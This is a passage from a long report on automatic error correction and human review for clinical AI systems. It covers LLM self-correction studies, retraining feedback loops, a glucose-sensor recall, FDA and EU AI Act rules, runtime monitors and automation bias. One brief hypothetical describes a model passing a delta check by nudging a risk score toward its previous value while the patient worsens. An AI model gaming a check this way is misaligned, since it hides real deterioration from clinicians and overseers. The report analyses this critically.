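Claude 3 Haiku corrected more errors than it recognised, probably because it sometimes solved the problem again and reached a different answer. Hints taken from the models' own attempts to locate the error made two of the models worse. Li writes in the summary that hints hurt all three, but DeepSeek-Chat went from five corrections to eight, a difference too small to mean much.

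Li gave the models only wrong answers to check, so the results don't show how often the models would spoil correct answers. A high recognition score also doesn't show that a model can tell wrong answers from right ones, because a model that called every answer wrong would score 100%.

Later work suggests that models locate errors better when they write their reasoning as separate steps. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found this in tests of eight models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the larger models benefited most. After a model located an error, the software could return to the last correct step and generate a new continuation.

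Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the reasoning of a range of open-weight models. The models often corrected these errors as they continued. This looks better than the 2023 result, but planted errors may be easier to correct than a model's own. If a model would normally have got a step right, it already has what it needs to fix an error planted there, but its own mistake may come from a misunderstanding that also affects the check.

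The apparent source of an error can also affect whether a model rejects it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models by presenting the same wrong claim either as part of their own reasoning or as a message from a user, a tool or a stored memory. In 30 trials per setting, Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected an arithmetic error in its own reasoning, but did so 87% of the time when the error appeared as a stored memory. With the most effective source label, the rate rose from 40% to 90% for GPT-4o and from 53% to 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.

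These figures count explicit objections, and the models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error. Changing the label could therefore help software that detects objections, but it did not make the final answers more accurate.

A model can miss most of the errors in a document even when it reviews it in a new session, without the earlier conversation. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors across 30 items (code, documents and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them under four conditions. The model found between 22% and 28% of the errors in each condition. Reviewing in a new session worked better overall than reviewing twice in the same session, but not significantly better than reviewing once in the same session. Song withdrew some stronger claims after finding that one set of review records could not be verified. The program that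 matched the model's comments to the planted errors may also have missed some valid finds. Even so, the low rates are a reason not to treat a self-review that finds no errors as evidence that a document is correct.

### How often self-correction spoils a right answer

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) measured how often recent models fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones without outside feedback. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Large and several versions of Gemini. The published figures are shares of all answers, so the table divides the fixed share by the share that was wrong at first, and the spoiled share by the share that was right at first. The last column applies the resulting rates to the invented service's 650 flagged outputs.

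| Model and task | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Effect on 650 flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 74% | 0% | About 120 fewer errors |
| DeepSeek V3.1, logic puzzles | 68% | 0.5% | About 105 fewer errors |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, multiple-choice reasoning | 25% | 3.5% | About 25 fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 20% | 38% | About 155 more errors |
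| DeepSeek V3.1, expert exam questions | 17% | 63% | About 280 more errors |

In the published test, self-correction changed most of DeepSeek V3.1's right answers on the expert exam to wrong ones, but accuracy still rose from 13.5% to 20% because so few answers had been right to begin with. Three-quarters of the invented service's flagged outputs are right, so the same rates would make many right outputs wrong. Better accuracy on a very hard test is therefore weak evidence that a repair will help with ordinary flagged outputs.

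The logic puzzles ask for a set of true and false values that satisfies a list of conditions. Finding the values can be hard, but to check them, the model only has to put them into each condition. This is probably why the models spoiled so few right answers. Gemini 3 Pro Preview also stayed below its break-even spoiling rate of about 8% on the reasoning questions, although its accuracy gain, from 84.0% to 85.1%, was not statistically significant.

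None of these tasks is medical, so the last column illustrates the arithmetic and does not predict what would happen in a hospital.

### Giving a model exact feedback

Software outside the model can detect and locate errors for the model. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a method that extracts mathematical claims while a model is still writing its reasoning and checks them by calculation. If a claim fails, the software stops the model, deletes everything after the faulty step, and adds a short note that the two sides of the equation have different values, without giving the right answer. The model then continues from there. The software can step in at most three times per question.

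In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well 19 models use such feedback on writing tasks with rules that a program can check exactly. One group of tasks required an exact word count and certain phrases. Another required particular words, sometimes in particular positions. The third required a certain number of sentences and also forbade some words or limited sentence length. After each draft, the program listed every rule that the text still broke, and the model had up to eight revisions to satisfy them all.

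| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

These rows include the highest and lowest means of the 19 models. Model size does not explain the whole range, since Llama 3.1 8B did better than Qwen3 32B, which has about four times as many parameters. The quality of the first draft does not explain it all either, since Llama succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than three other models when all four revised identical drafts to an exact length.

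Depending on the type of task, 79% to 90% of failed attempts contained a draft identical to an earlier one. Among the exact-length tasks still unsolved after four revisions, those with more repetition were much less likely to be solved later. Deleting the earlier conversation helped Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B write something new when they were stuck, but only 22% and 8% of those attempts, respectively, then succeeded. An operator could reasonably make the software stop and refer the case for human review as soon as a draft repeats.

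The results show that the strongest models can almost always meet a written rule when a program reports exactly how they broke it. For these models and tasks, the earlier difficulty in acting on good feedback has nearly disappeared. The remaining question is whether anyone can write a program that gives such feedback.

A program can determine whether a text meets a required word count, but no equivalent program exists for a diagnosis, because whether a patient has pneumonia is a fact about the patient's lungs. The available checks test only related properties, so a model can pass them and still be wrong. For example, a model might be prompted to revise a risk score that failed the delta check. It can pass by moving the score closer to the previous one even if the patient has become much worse, and the revised score would then be wrong but no longer flagged.

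A program can usefully check some parts of a clinical document. For example, it can compare the antibiotic and dose in a discharge letter with the hospital's drug chart and return the letter for correction if they differ. This check can confirm that the letter matches the chart, but not that the doctor chose the right antibiotic.

### Repairing the model itself

When drift affects many patients, correcting each output separately leaves the cause in place. The usual automatic response is to retrain the model on recent data. If a faulty sensor has corrupted those data, the new model learns from the fault. Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Healing Machine Learning*, propose finding the cause first, in a process with four parts:

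1. *Monitoring* estimates how likely it is that the model has got worse.
2. *Diagnosis* assigns probabilities to possible causes, such as 95% for bad data and 3% for a changed relation between the inputs and the answer.
3. *Adaptation* proposes repairs that suit those causes, such as removing impossible ages before retraining.
4. *Testing* tries each repair on recent data and adopts the best one only if it does better than leaving the model alone.

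The team built a version that uses statistical tests to monitor the model and GPT-4, an older language model, to diagnose problems and propose repairs. In the first of six experiments, they simulated a model that predicts diabetes. They then changed the relation between the inputs and the disease and made some values in three of the eight inputs far too large.

| Method | Accuracy, 1% of values corrupted | 5% corrupted | 20% corrupted |
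|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 43% | 44% | 46% |
| Train a new model on recent data | 77% | 69% | 61% |
| Self-healing system | 95% | 90% | 70% |

The self-healing system did much better, but the comparison does not show that it needed a language model. The best repair was always to remove corrupted data, and in one example GPT-4 proposed filtering out ages above 187 and HbA1c above 21%, among other values. Ordinary limits on plausible values would catch many of the same entries. A fairer comparison would include a method that applies such limits and then retrains.

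The second experiment used five real datasets, including flights, weather and electricity prices. The researchers multiplied some inputs by a constant, as a wrong unit would, and gave the system no immediate access to the right answers. The system worked out the change and restored the values. Accuracy rose to 70% on the poker data, where the best alternative reached 49%, but only to 56% on the flight data, where the best alternative reached 54%. The system reconstructs inputs, as the autoassociative network does, but by a different method. It works only when the fault follows a pattern that the software can reverse.

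The other four experiments each examined one part of the system. For monitoring, the researchers made the drift detector more sensitive. The extra false alarms did little harm because the system kept the old model whenever no repair beat it. For diagnosis, GPT-4 identified the corrupted input better when the corruption was larger and more common, so a subtle bias like the lactate analyser's would probably be harder to diagnose. For adaptation, the proposed repairs became less effective as more values were corrupted, and a larger test set helped the system choose between them. For testing, repairs chosen by testing them on recent data did better than the ones GPT-4 had listed first.

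When software tests many repairs and picks the best scorer, its score tends to be too high. If ten candidate models are each right 80% of the time and the software tests each on a different sample of 100 cases, the best will score about 86% by luck. The hospital should test the chosen model again on cases that weren't used to choose it.

The whole process took 20 to 40 seconds in the experiments, but it usually needs recent cases with known answers. A laboratory can get those by measuring stored samples again. For a model that predicts death within two weeks, the newest complete cases are two weeks old, and treatment prompted by the model's alarms may have changed some of the outcomes. While the hospital waits for these cases, it has to keep using the old model, switch to the fallback or send more cases to human reviewers.

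## Where automatic correction must stop in clinical and safety-critical use

Testing a repair on recent cases works only if the correct answers are available and the system has not influenced them. In clinical use, either condition can fail. Even a repair that passes its test can erase evidence of the original fault or leave a hospital with a changed model that nobody has assessed.

### Faults that no calculation can undo

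Suppose a laboratory receives two blood tubes from the same ward. Patient A's creatinine is usually 6.0 mg/dL, but today's result is 2.0. Patient B's is usually 2.0, but today's result is 6.0. The labels may have been swapped, or A may have just had dialysis, which removes creatinine, while B's kidneys are failing. In the second case, automatically swapping the labels back would give B the usual result of 2.0 and hide an emergency. Both explanations produce the same numbers, so better software would not help, and somebody has to draw new blood to find out which is right.

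A lost sample poses the same problem. Software can predict today's potassium from earlier results, but the prediction contains no information about what has happened to the patient since then. If the system releases it as a measurement, a clinician could take it as evidence that nothing has changed.

### The glucose-sensor recall

A continuous glucose monitor is a small sensor worn on the skin that measures glucose day and night. People with diabetes use its readings to decide how much insulin to take. The US Food and Drug Administration notice *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* covers certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus sensors, made by Abbott Diabetes Care, that gave readings below the true level. Over a long period, such readings can lead a wearer to eat too much carbohydrate or to skip or delay insulin.

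If a wearer's true glucose is 260 mg/dL but the sensor shows a steady 140, most of the checks described earlier would miss the error.

| Check | Result for the false reading of 140 |
|---|---|
| Plausible limits | Passes, because 140 is an ordinary value |
| Change since the last reading | Passes, because earlier readings from the same sensor were also too low |
| Alarm for high glucose | Stays silent |
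| Average of several readings | Still about 140, because averaging does not remove bias |
| Finger-prick test with a separate meter | Shows the difference |

Only the finger-prick test adds new information. Abbott advised wearers to use a meter when readings did not match their symptoms or expectations, but a wearer who feels well may see no reason to test. The sensors are intended to replace finger-prick tests for most treatment decisions, so many wearers would have had no second measurement to compare.

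By 14 November 2025, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to the alert reproduced in the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*. Abbott wrote to customers on 24 November, and the FDA issued its early alert on 2 December. By 7 January 2026, the number of serious injuries had risen to 860, while the number of deaths was still seven. The FDA gave the recall its most serious classification on 4 February. The later count may include injuries that happened before the letter but were reported afterward, so it does not show how well the warning worked. A report of an associated injury also does not prove that the sensor caused the injury.

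HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reports that about 3 million sensors were affected. Abbott said about 60 of the injuries known at that time, and none of the deaths, occurred in the United States. The 860 injuries work out to roughly one per 3,500 affected sensors, too few for most doctors to notice a pattern among their own patients.

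Once Abbott had identified the faulty sensors, wearers could enter a serial number on a website to check whether theirs was affected. Abbott told them to stop using affected sensors immediately and offered free replacements, but it did not offer a formula for correcting the readings. Such a formula would have to account for the size of each sensor's error, and even the direction of the error varies between faults. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring CGM Sensor Recall* concerns other FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors that could read too high, with two reported injuries and no deaths. Adding a fixed amount to every reading would make that fault worse and could lead wearers to take too much insulin, which can cause a dangerous fall in glucose.

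### Models that change their own training data

A model that affects treatment also affects the outcomes its developer later uses to retrain it. If an alarm leads a nurse to give antibiotics and the patient recovers, the record shows a high-risk patient who stayed well. A model retrained on such records can learn that similar patients are at low risk.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) showed in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that when a model is repeatedly updated in a way that ignores this effect, successive scores can settle at a point where they predict their own effect, or swing between two values indefinitely.

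A hypothetical example shows how the swing happens. In one group of patients, 60% deteriorate without extra treatment and 20% deteriorate with it. Clinicians treat every patient whose score is above 0.55. After each version of the model has been in use for a while, the developer trains the next one only on the latest outcomes.

| Version | Score for the group | Treatment | Patients who deteriorate |
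|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | Yes | 20% |
| 2 | 0.20 | No | 60% |
| 3 | 0.60 | Yes | 20% |
| 4 | 0.20 | No | 60% |

Every version fits its training data perfectly, but every second version withholds treatment from patients who need it. More data or a better learning method would only make the model follow this alternation more exactly.

If clinicians respond gradually to the score, it can settle instead. Suppose the group's chance of deteriorating is 0.60 × (1 − 0.8 × score), because a higher score leads to more treatment. The first version gives a score of 0.60, and 31% of patients deteriorate while it is in use. The next versions give scores of 0.31, 0.45, 0.38 and 0.42, and later ones approach 0.41. The score is then perfectly calibrated, because 41% of patients deteriorate when clinicians respond to a score of 0.41. But about ten more patients in every 100 deteriorate than under the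 first version, which correctly predicted the risk without treatment.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated a related problem with a published model based on health records. When the model predicted a bad outcome for an untreated patient, the simulation had a set probability of marking the patient as treated. If it did so and the patient's record contained a bad outcome, it had a second probability of removing that outcome, to represent successful treatment. As both probabilities approached 100%, the model's measured accuracy fell significantly, although its predictions had not changed.

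Suppose a model raises 100 alarms, and 60 of those patients would deteriorate without treatment. If clinicians treat 80% of those 60 and treatment works half the time, 24 stay well, and only 36 of the 100 alarms look correct. Software that retrains a model whenever its measured accuracy drops would replace this one, even though its accuracy appeared to drop only because treatment worked.

Steady accuracy can be misleading too. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies conditions under which a model harms patients while its predictions stay accurate. For example, if doctors withhold intensive treatment because a model predicts death, more of those patients will die and the prediction will look right. This can happen with a single model that nobody retrains. The study also found that when a model becomes worse at separating high-risk from low-risk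 patients, this can be a sign that it is helping patients.

A hospital can reduce these problems by recording which patients received treatment because of an alarm and estimating what would have happened to them without it. That estimate relies on assumptions about how well the treatment works. Treating a randomly chosen group of patients without the model's advice would give better evidence, but this is hard to justify if the hospital already believes that the alarm saves lives.

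### Error amplification

A second feedback loop arises when a model's outputs become the labels for its next version. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that retraining on such data can make a model more useful while amplifying its biases. The study tested this on image classification, labelling people's roles in pictures, and language modelling.

Retraining an injury-coding model on its own labels can make a common code look more common than it is. Suppose 1,000 hand-coded reports contain the same vague wording, and the correct code is "fall" for 600 of them and "struck by object" for 400. A model that always picks the more likely code will label the next 1,000 such reports as falls. If the developer adds these labeled reports to the training data, the share of falls rises from 60% to 80%. It reaches 87% after a second batch of 1,000 and 90% after a third, although the real share is still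 60%.

A model that picked "fall" at random 60% of the time would keep the share near 60%. *Data Feedback Loops* likewise found that behaviour close to random sampling often gives better calibration and more stable feedback. However, random choice is less accurate for individual reports, giving the right code only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% for always choosing "fall". An operator who needs the best answer for each report should keep the more likely code, mark it as chosen by the model, and leave it out of the training data until a person has checked it.

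### Repairs that hide the fault

Suppose a hospital's software adjusts lactate results every night so that the ward's average stays at 2.0 mmol/L. If the analyser starts reading 0.2 too high, the software subtracts 0.2 and the results are right again, but the analyser can then keep getting worse for weeks without anyone noticing. If a wave of infections instead raises patients' true average to 2.2, the software subtracts 0.2 from correct results and makes every patient look healthier. The corrected average is 2.0 in both cases, so staff would need the raw results and a control sample to tell whether the analyser or the patients had changed.

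Repaired values can also distort later repairs. In the earlier example, software estimated a missing lactate from heart rate, with a typical error of 0.4 mmol/L. The estimates all lie on a straight line. If they replace a random half of the lactate values in the record and a developer refits the formula, the typical error will appear to fall to 0.28 mmol/L (0.4 × √0.5), and the correlation between heart rate and lactate will appear to rise from 0.60 to 0.73. The hospital would then have false evidence for trusting the formula more, even though its accuracy hasn't improved.

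To prevent this, the system should store the original value beside the repaired one, with the time, the reason for the change, and the versions of the software and model that produced the output. Investigators can then rerun old cases without the repair, and developers can leave estimated values out of training. The system must keep the raw values for as long as a fault could go undetected.

The number of repairs is a useful measure. If software that normally replaces 50 heart-rate readings a day on a ward starts replacing 200, the ward probably has a faulty monitor, even if every repaired record looks normal.

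### Why a changed model needs a new test

A model's test results apply only to the version tested. Retraining can fix some errors and introduce others, so better average performance does not guarantee a safer service.

The hypothetical service makes 200 errors a day, and its flag catches 80% of them, so it misses 40. Suppose retraining cuts the total to 180, of which 80 are errors the old version also made and 100 are new. The flag still catches 80% of the old errors but only 40% of the new ones, because the developer tuned it on the old version's errors. It now misses 16 old errors and 60 new ones, a total of 76, which is almost double the previous number even though the model makes fewer errors overall. The developer therefore has to test the model, the flag and the trigger together after each change.

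Repairing a single input does not create a new model if the developer tested the complete system with that repair included.

### What American makers may change in advance

Makers of medical devices in the United States generally need a new FDA review before a change that affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan*, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022, lets them get permission for some of these changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued as final guidance in August 2025) sets out what the agency recommends for devices whose software uses AI.

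A plan has three parts. The last column shows what a maker could write for the hypothetical model that estimates risk from heart rate and lactate.

| Part | What the maker specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The planned changes and how the changed device should perform | Retrain the weights for heart rate and lactate; keep the same inputs and patients |
| Modification protocol | Data, retraining method, tests, pass marks and update procedure | Test on 2,000 new patients from three hospitals; reject any version that misses more deteriorating patients than the current one |
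| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks | A retrained model may learn from treated patients; record every treatment that follows an alarm |

If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can introduce the listed changes without another submission, provided it follows the protocol. The guidance covers both updates that install automatically and updates that need a person's decision. A change outside the plan, such as using the invented model for children, would normally need a new review. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the August guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission.

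The FDA recommends that test data be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites, which helps detect a model that has adapted to one hospital's practices. When a maker seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one, the law requires the comparison to use the existing device as it was before any changes made under its plan. Otherwise, each new device could be slightly worse than the last and still look equivalent.

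The guidance is not binding, and a maker may propose another approach that complies with the law. But because these plans must describe specific changes in advance, they are a poor fit for software that invents a new repair for each fault, such as the self-healing system that used GPT-4. A maker could more easily specify a short list of permitted repairs and let the software choose among them.

### Oversight and feedback under the EU AI Act

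The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest requirements on *high-risk* systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Two of the Act's articles are directly relevant to automatic correction.

The first concerns human oversight, and its text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate:

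- understand its limits and detect anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret, ignore or reverse an output
- interrupt the system in a way that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Automatic repair can prevent a person from detecting an anomaly by removing it from view. Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection on its own. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

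The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and allows backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this. It also requires systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. This second requirement clearly covers a coding system that retrains on its own labels. It fits a fixed model less well, although doctors can still make such a model's predictions come true by acting on them.

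Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both but left their wording unchanged.

| Systems | Date the duties begin |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists directly, such as assessing creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

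A system on the market before its compliance date must comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For other systems, the exemption could discourage makers from correcting a drifting model, since a major correction would bring it under the full set of duties.

The rules for medical devices may change again. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection and can replace some of the Act's requirements, including those on oversight and feedback. Separately, the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would reform medical device law and amend the Act's list of product laws. The European Parliament's public health committee has since adopted a position on that reform, but the position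 is not yet law. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that members want to remove duplicate requirements for AI devices, have the Commission propose tailored rules, and exempt certain updates from complete reassessment.

### When stopping is dangerous

Switching a system off is safe only if something else can do its job. Wearers of the recalled glucose sensors could use a finger-prick meter. A patient on a ventilator needs the next breath within seconds, so software that flags its own settings as unreliable has to switch to safe ones instead of stopping. The same is true of software that controls an aircraft in flight.

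Aviation engineers address it with *runtime assurance*, in which a simple controller takes over from a complex one when danger approaches. Engineers can check the simple controller thoroughly, often with a mathematical proof, which is usually impossible for a large neural network. Several times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor calculates where that action could take the aircraft, allowing for wind, sensor error and delay.
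3. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the aircraft safe from there.
4. If it could, the proposed action goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately.
5. The learned controller gets control back only after the aircraft has regained a set margin of safety.

The monitor only has to make sure that a safe way out still exists, without checking whether the learned controller is right. It must therefore take over before the situation is certain to be dangerous, so some takeovers will be unnecessary.

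A hypothetical aircraft taxiing towards a stop line shows the tradeoff. It moves at 10 metres per second, and the simple controller can slow it by 2 metres per second every second. Braking takes 10² / (2 × 2) = 25 metres and a half-second delay adds 5 metres, so the aircraft needs 30 metres to stop. Its measured distance from the line has a standard deviation of 3 metres.

The learned controller normally starts braking about 50 metres from the line, with a standard deviation of 5 metres. In 10 of every 10,000 approaches, it does not brake at all. The simple controller takes over at a chosen distance from the line if braking has not started. The table assumes that the errors follow bell curves.

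| Takeover distance | Failures that still cross the line | Needless takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | 5 | 3 |
| 33 metres | 1.6 | 18 |
| 36 metres | 0.2 | 82 |
| 39 metres | 0.01 | About 300 |

The first three metres of extra margin prevent 3.4 crossings but cause 15 extra takeovers, while the last three prevent about 0.2 crossings and cause more than 200. Whether the extra takeovers are worthwhile depends on their consequences. A slightly early stop on an empty taxiway does little harm, but repeated sudden braking could injure passengers or lead the crew to switch the system off. Better distance sensors would reduce both crossings and takeovers, because the monitor would need less margin for error.

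The safe action also depends on where the aircraft is. Before it reaches the line, it should brake. If it has already entered an active runway, braking could leave it in the path of a landing aircraft, so the simple controller may have to finish the crossing. Even a correct proof that the controller always stops the aircraft within 30 metres would not show that stopping on the runway is safe.

Hospitals can use the same arrangement. If a monitor detects that an insulin pump's glucose sensor is unreliable, it could switch the pump to a fixed background dose set by a doctor and sound an alarm. But the monitor also needs reliable input. If it uses the same falsely low glucose readings as the main controller, it will not detect that the patient's glucose is rising.

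### The case for more automatic correction

Caution about automatic correction can also harm patients, because old models become less accurate while new ones await approval. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated five years of use (2019–2024) of a model that predicts which patients at a children's emergency department will need a hospital bed. The model's separation is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen admitted child above a randomly chosen child who was not admitted.

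| Model | Separation, 2019 | Separation, 2024 | Daily bed error, 2019 | Daily bed error, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 85.2% | 79.9% | 2.73 | 10.6 |
| Retrained weekly | 85.1% | 83.8% | 2.47 | 1.78 |

By the end, the model that was never retrained had an error about six times as large. Its performance at ranking patients had fallen by only five percentage points, but it increasingly underestimated admissions among the children it predicted were most likely to be admitted.

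Retraining can help even when it is not very frequent. The average daily bed error was 2.57 with weekly retraining, 2.61 with fortnightly and 2.73 with monthly, and the differences were not statistically significant. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* found a similar pattern over six years. Average separation was 87.5% without retraining, 89.3% with retraining every six months and 89.2% every three months.

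Retraining less often leaves more time for testing and gives harmful versions fewer chances to get through. Suppose 5% of retrained versions are harmful and the hospital's tests catch 80% of these. Each update then has a 1% chance of introducing a harmful version. The chance of introducing at least one over a year is about 41% with weekly updates and 11% with monthly ones. Monthly updates may involve larger changes, so the true difference could be smaller. With monthly updates, a person can realistically review all 12 test reports a year, and the hospital would keep almost all the benefit of retraining.

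Both studies replayed past records, so the models' predictions could not affect which patients doctors admitted. In live use, a prediction that a child will need a bed could make staff more likely to admit the child, and the next version of the model would learn from that decision. The results are good evidence that retraining can correct drift, but not that it stays safe once staff act on the predictions.

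Automation is easier to justify for small, fast corrections than for changes to the model. A sensor that reports every minute produces 1,440 readings a day, and no hospital has enough reviewers to check them all. Software can switch from a loose chest electrode to a finger clip within seconds, while a nurse may be busy with another patient. The switch is easy to reverse, and staff can compare the two readings later.

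Software also applies a rule the same way every time, while tired reviewers may not. That consistency makes a tested repair more dependable, but it also means that a mistaken rule affects every patient it applies to. A hospital can limit the damage by trying a new repair on a small share of cases and checking the results before extending it to the rest.

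## Sending cases to people and making their review count

Some flagged cases have no safe automatic repair, so a person has to decide them. That person can still miss the error if the referral leaves out the evidence, and a correct answer is of little use if it comes too late for the patient.

### What a referral should contain

Suppose a nurse mistypes a lactate of 2.0 as 20 for the patient in the earlier example. The risk score jumps from 0.50 to 0.9999, and the software holds it. The referral could look like this:

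| Item | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the flag | Risk rose from 0.50 to 0.9999 in an hour because lactate rose from 2.0 to 20 | The reviewer has to search the record for whatever is odd |
| Raw data | Lactate of 20, typed by hand at 14:05; heart rate 100 | The reviewer can't tell a typing slip from a very ill patient |
| Repair tried | Software estimated a lactate of 2.2 from the heart rate, which gives a risk of 0.52 | The reviewer may mistake the estimate for a measurement |
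| Deadline | 14:20 | An urgent case waits behind routine ones |
| If nobody answers | Call the doctor on duty and request a new blood test | The case stays in the queue and nobody treats the patient |

Designers can easily forget the last row because they tend to assume that somebody will answer. If nobody does by the deadline, releasing the score would make the flag pointless, and deleting the score could hide an emergency. The right default depends on the harm from waiting. For example, an injury report can stay uncoded for a week, which would be too long for a possible case of sepsis.

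In Utah, the company Doctronic runs an AI system that renews existing prescriptions and sends some cases to doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets the terms. The patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label, and the software compares it with pharmacy records from the Surescripts network. If those records show a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Pharmacists can also send any AI renewal to a doctor, and patients can ask for a doctor at any point.

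If the software cannot read the label or match the patient's name, however, the patient gets only an email address for technical support under the contract. No clinician learns that the patient may be about to run out of a heart medicine. Utah already has a possible fallback, since a pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine that the pharmacy has on file without the prescriber's authorisation, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The failure message could include instructions to ask for one.

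### Asking for the reviewer's judgment before or after the model's answer

A reviewer can accept or change the model's answer, or commit to their own answer before seeing the model's. Showing the model's answer first makes review easier, but the reviewer may accept a wrong answer they would not have reached alone.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's. They made the first ten suggestions correct and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

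| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group gave wrong answers in more than half of the cases where the system's suggestion was wrong. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have taught the radiologists to trust the system. Reviewers of flagged outputs might do better, because they are warned from the start that something may be wrong.

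*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment that included cases without AI advice. In it, 457 American hospital clinicians read written cases and gave the cause of each patient's breathing failure. They were right 73.0% of the time on their own. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, but advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. One of the biased models tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

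The team also tried showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. With the biased model, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without advice, and the difference between results with and without these images could have been due to chance. Attaching this kind of explanation to a referral is therefore poor protection against a wrong answer.

Asking reviewers for their judgment before they see the AI's advice changes their behaviour. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to identify findings in animals' X-rays with AI advice. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They took no longer to finish the task, although a study of 19 people could easily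 miss a modest difference.

The value of an independent answer depends on how often the model is right. The invented service refers 650 outputs a day, of which 160 are wrong. Suppose reviewers miss 50% of the errors when they see the model's answer first, but only 20% when they answer independently. They would then catch 48 more errors a day by answering independently. But the other 490 outputs are right, and if committing to an answer also led reviewers to overrule another 10% of those, the 49 new errors would cancel the gain. A second reviewer for disagreements could prevent some of these new errors but would add work.

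A hospital can measure how seeing the model's answer affects its own reviewers by hiding that answer in a random tenth of referrals. If reviewers reach the same answer as the model in 75% of these cases but accept its answer in 90% of the rest, seeing the answer is changing what they decide. The hospital then needs the correct answers to find out whether those decisions are better.

### Alerts that staff dismiss

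Reviewers can also dismiss the flag itself. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

Careful and careless reviewers can both have a high dismissal rate. Only about 25% of the invented service's flags are on wrong outputs, so perfect reviewers would dismiss about 75% of them. Reviewers who dismissed a random 75% without looking would have the same rate, but they would release 120 of the 160 wrong outputs.

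More alerts can also lower the attention each one gets. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*. For each extra reminder in the same patient visit, the clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder, and they also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. The study was observational, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of patient who sets off many reminders. The findings are still a good reason to send one referral for a loose sensor instead of a new one every minute.

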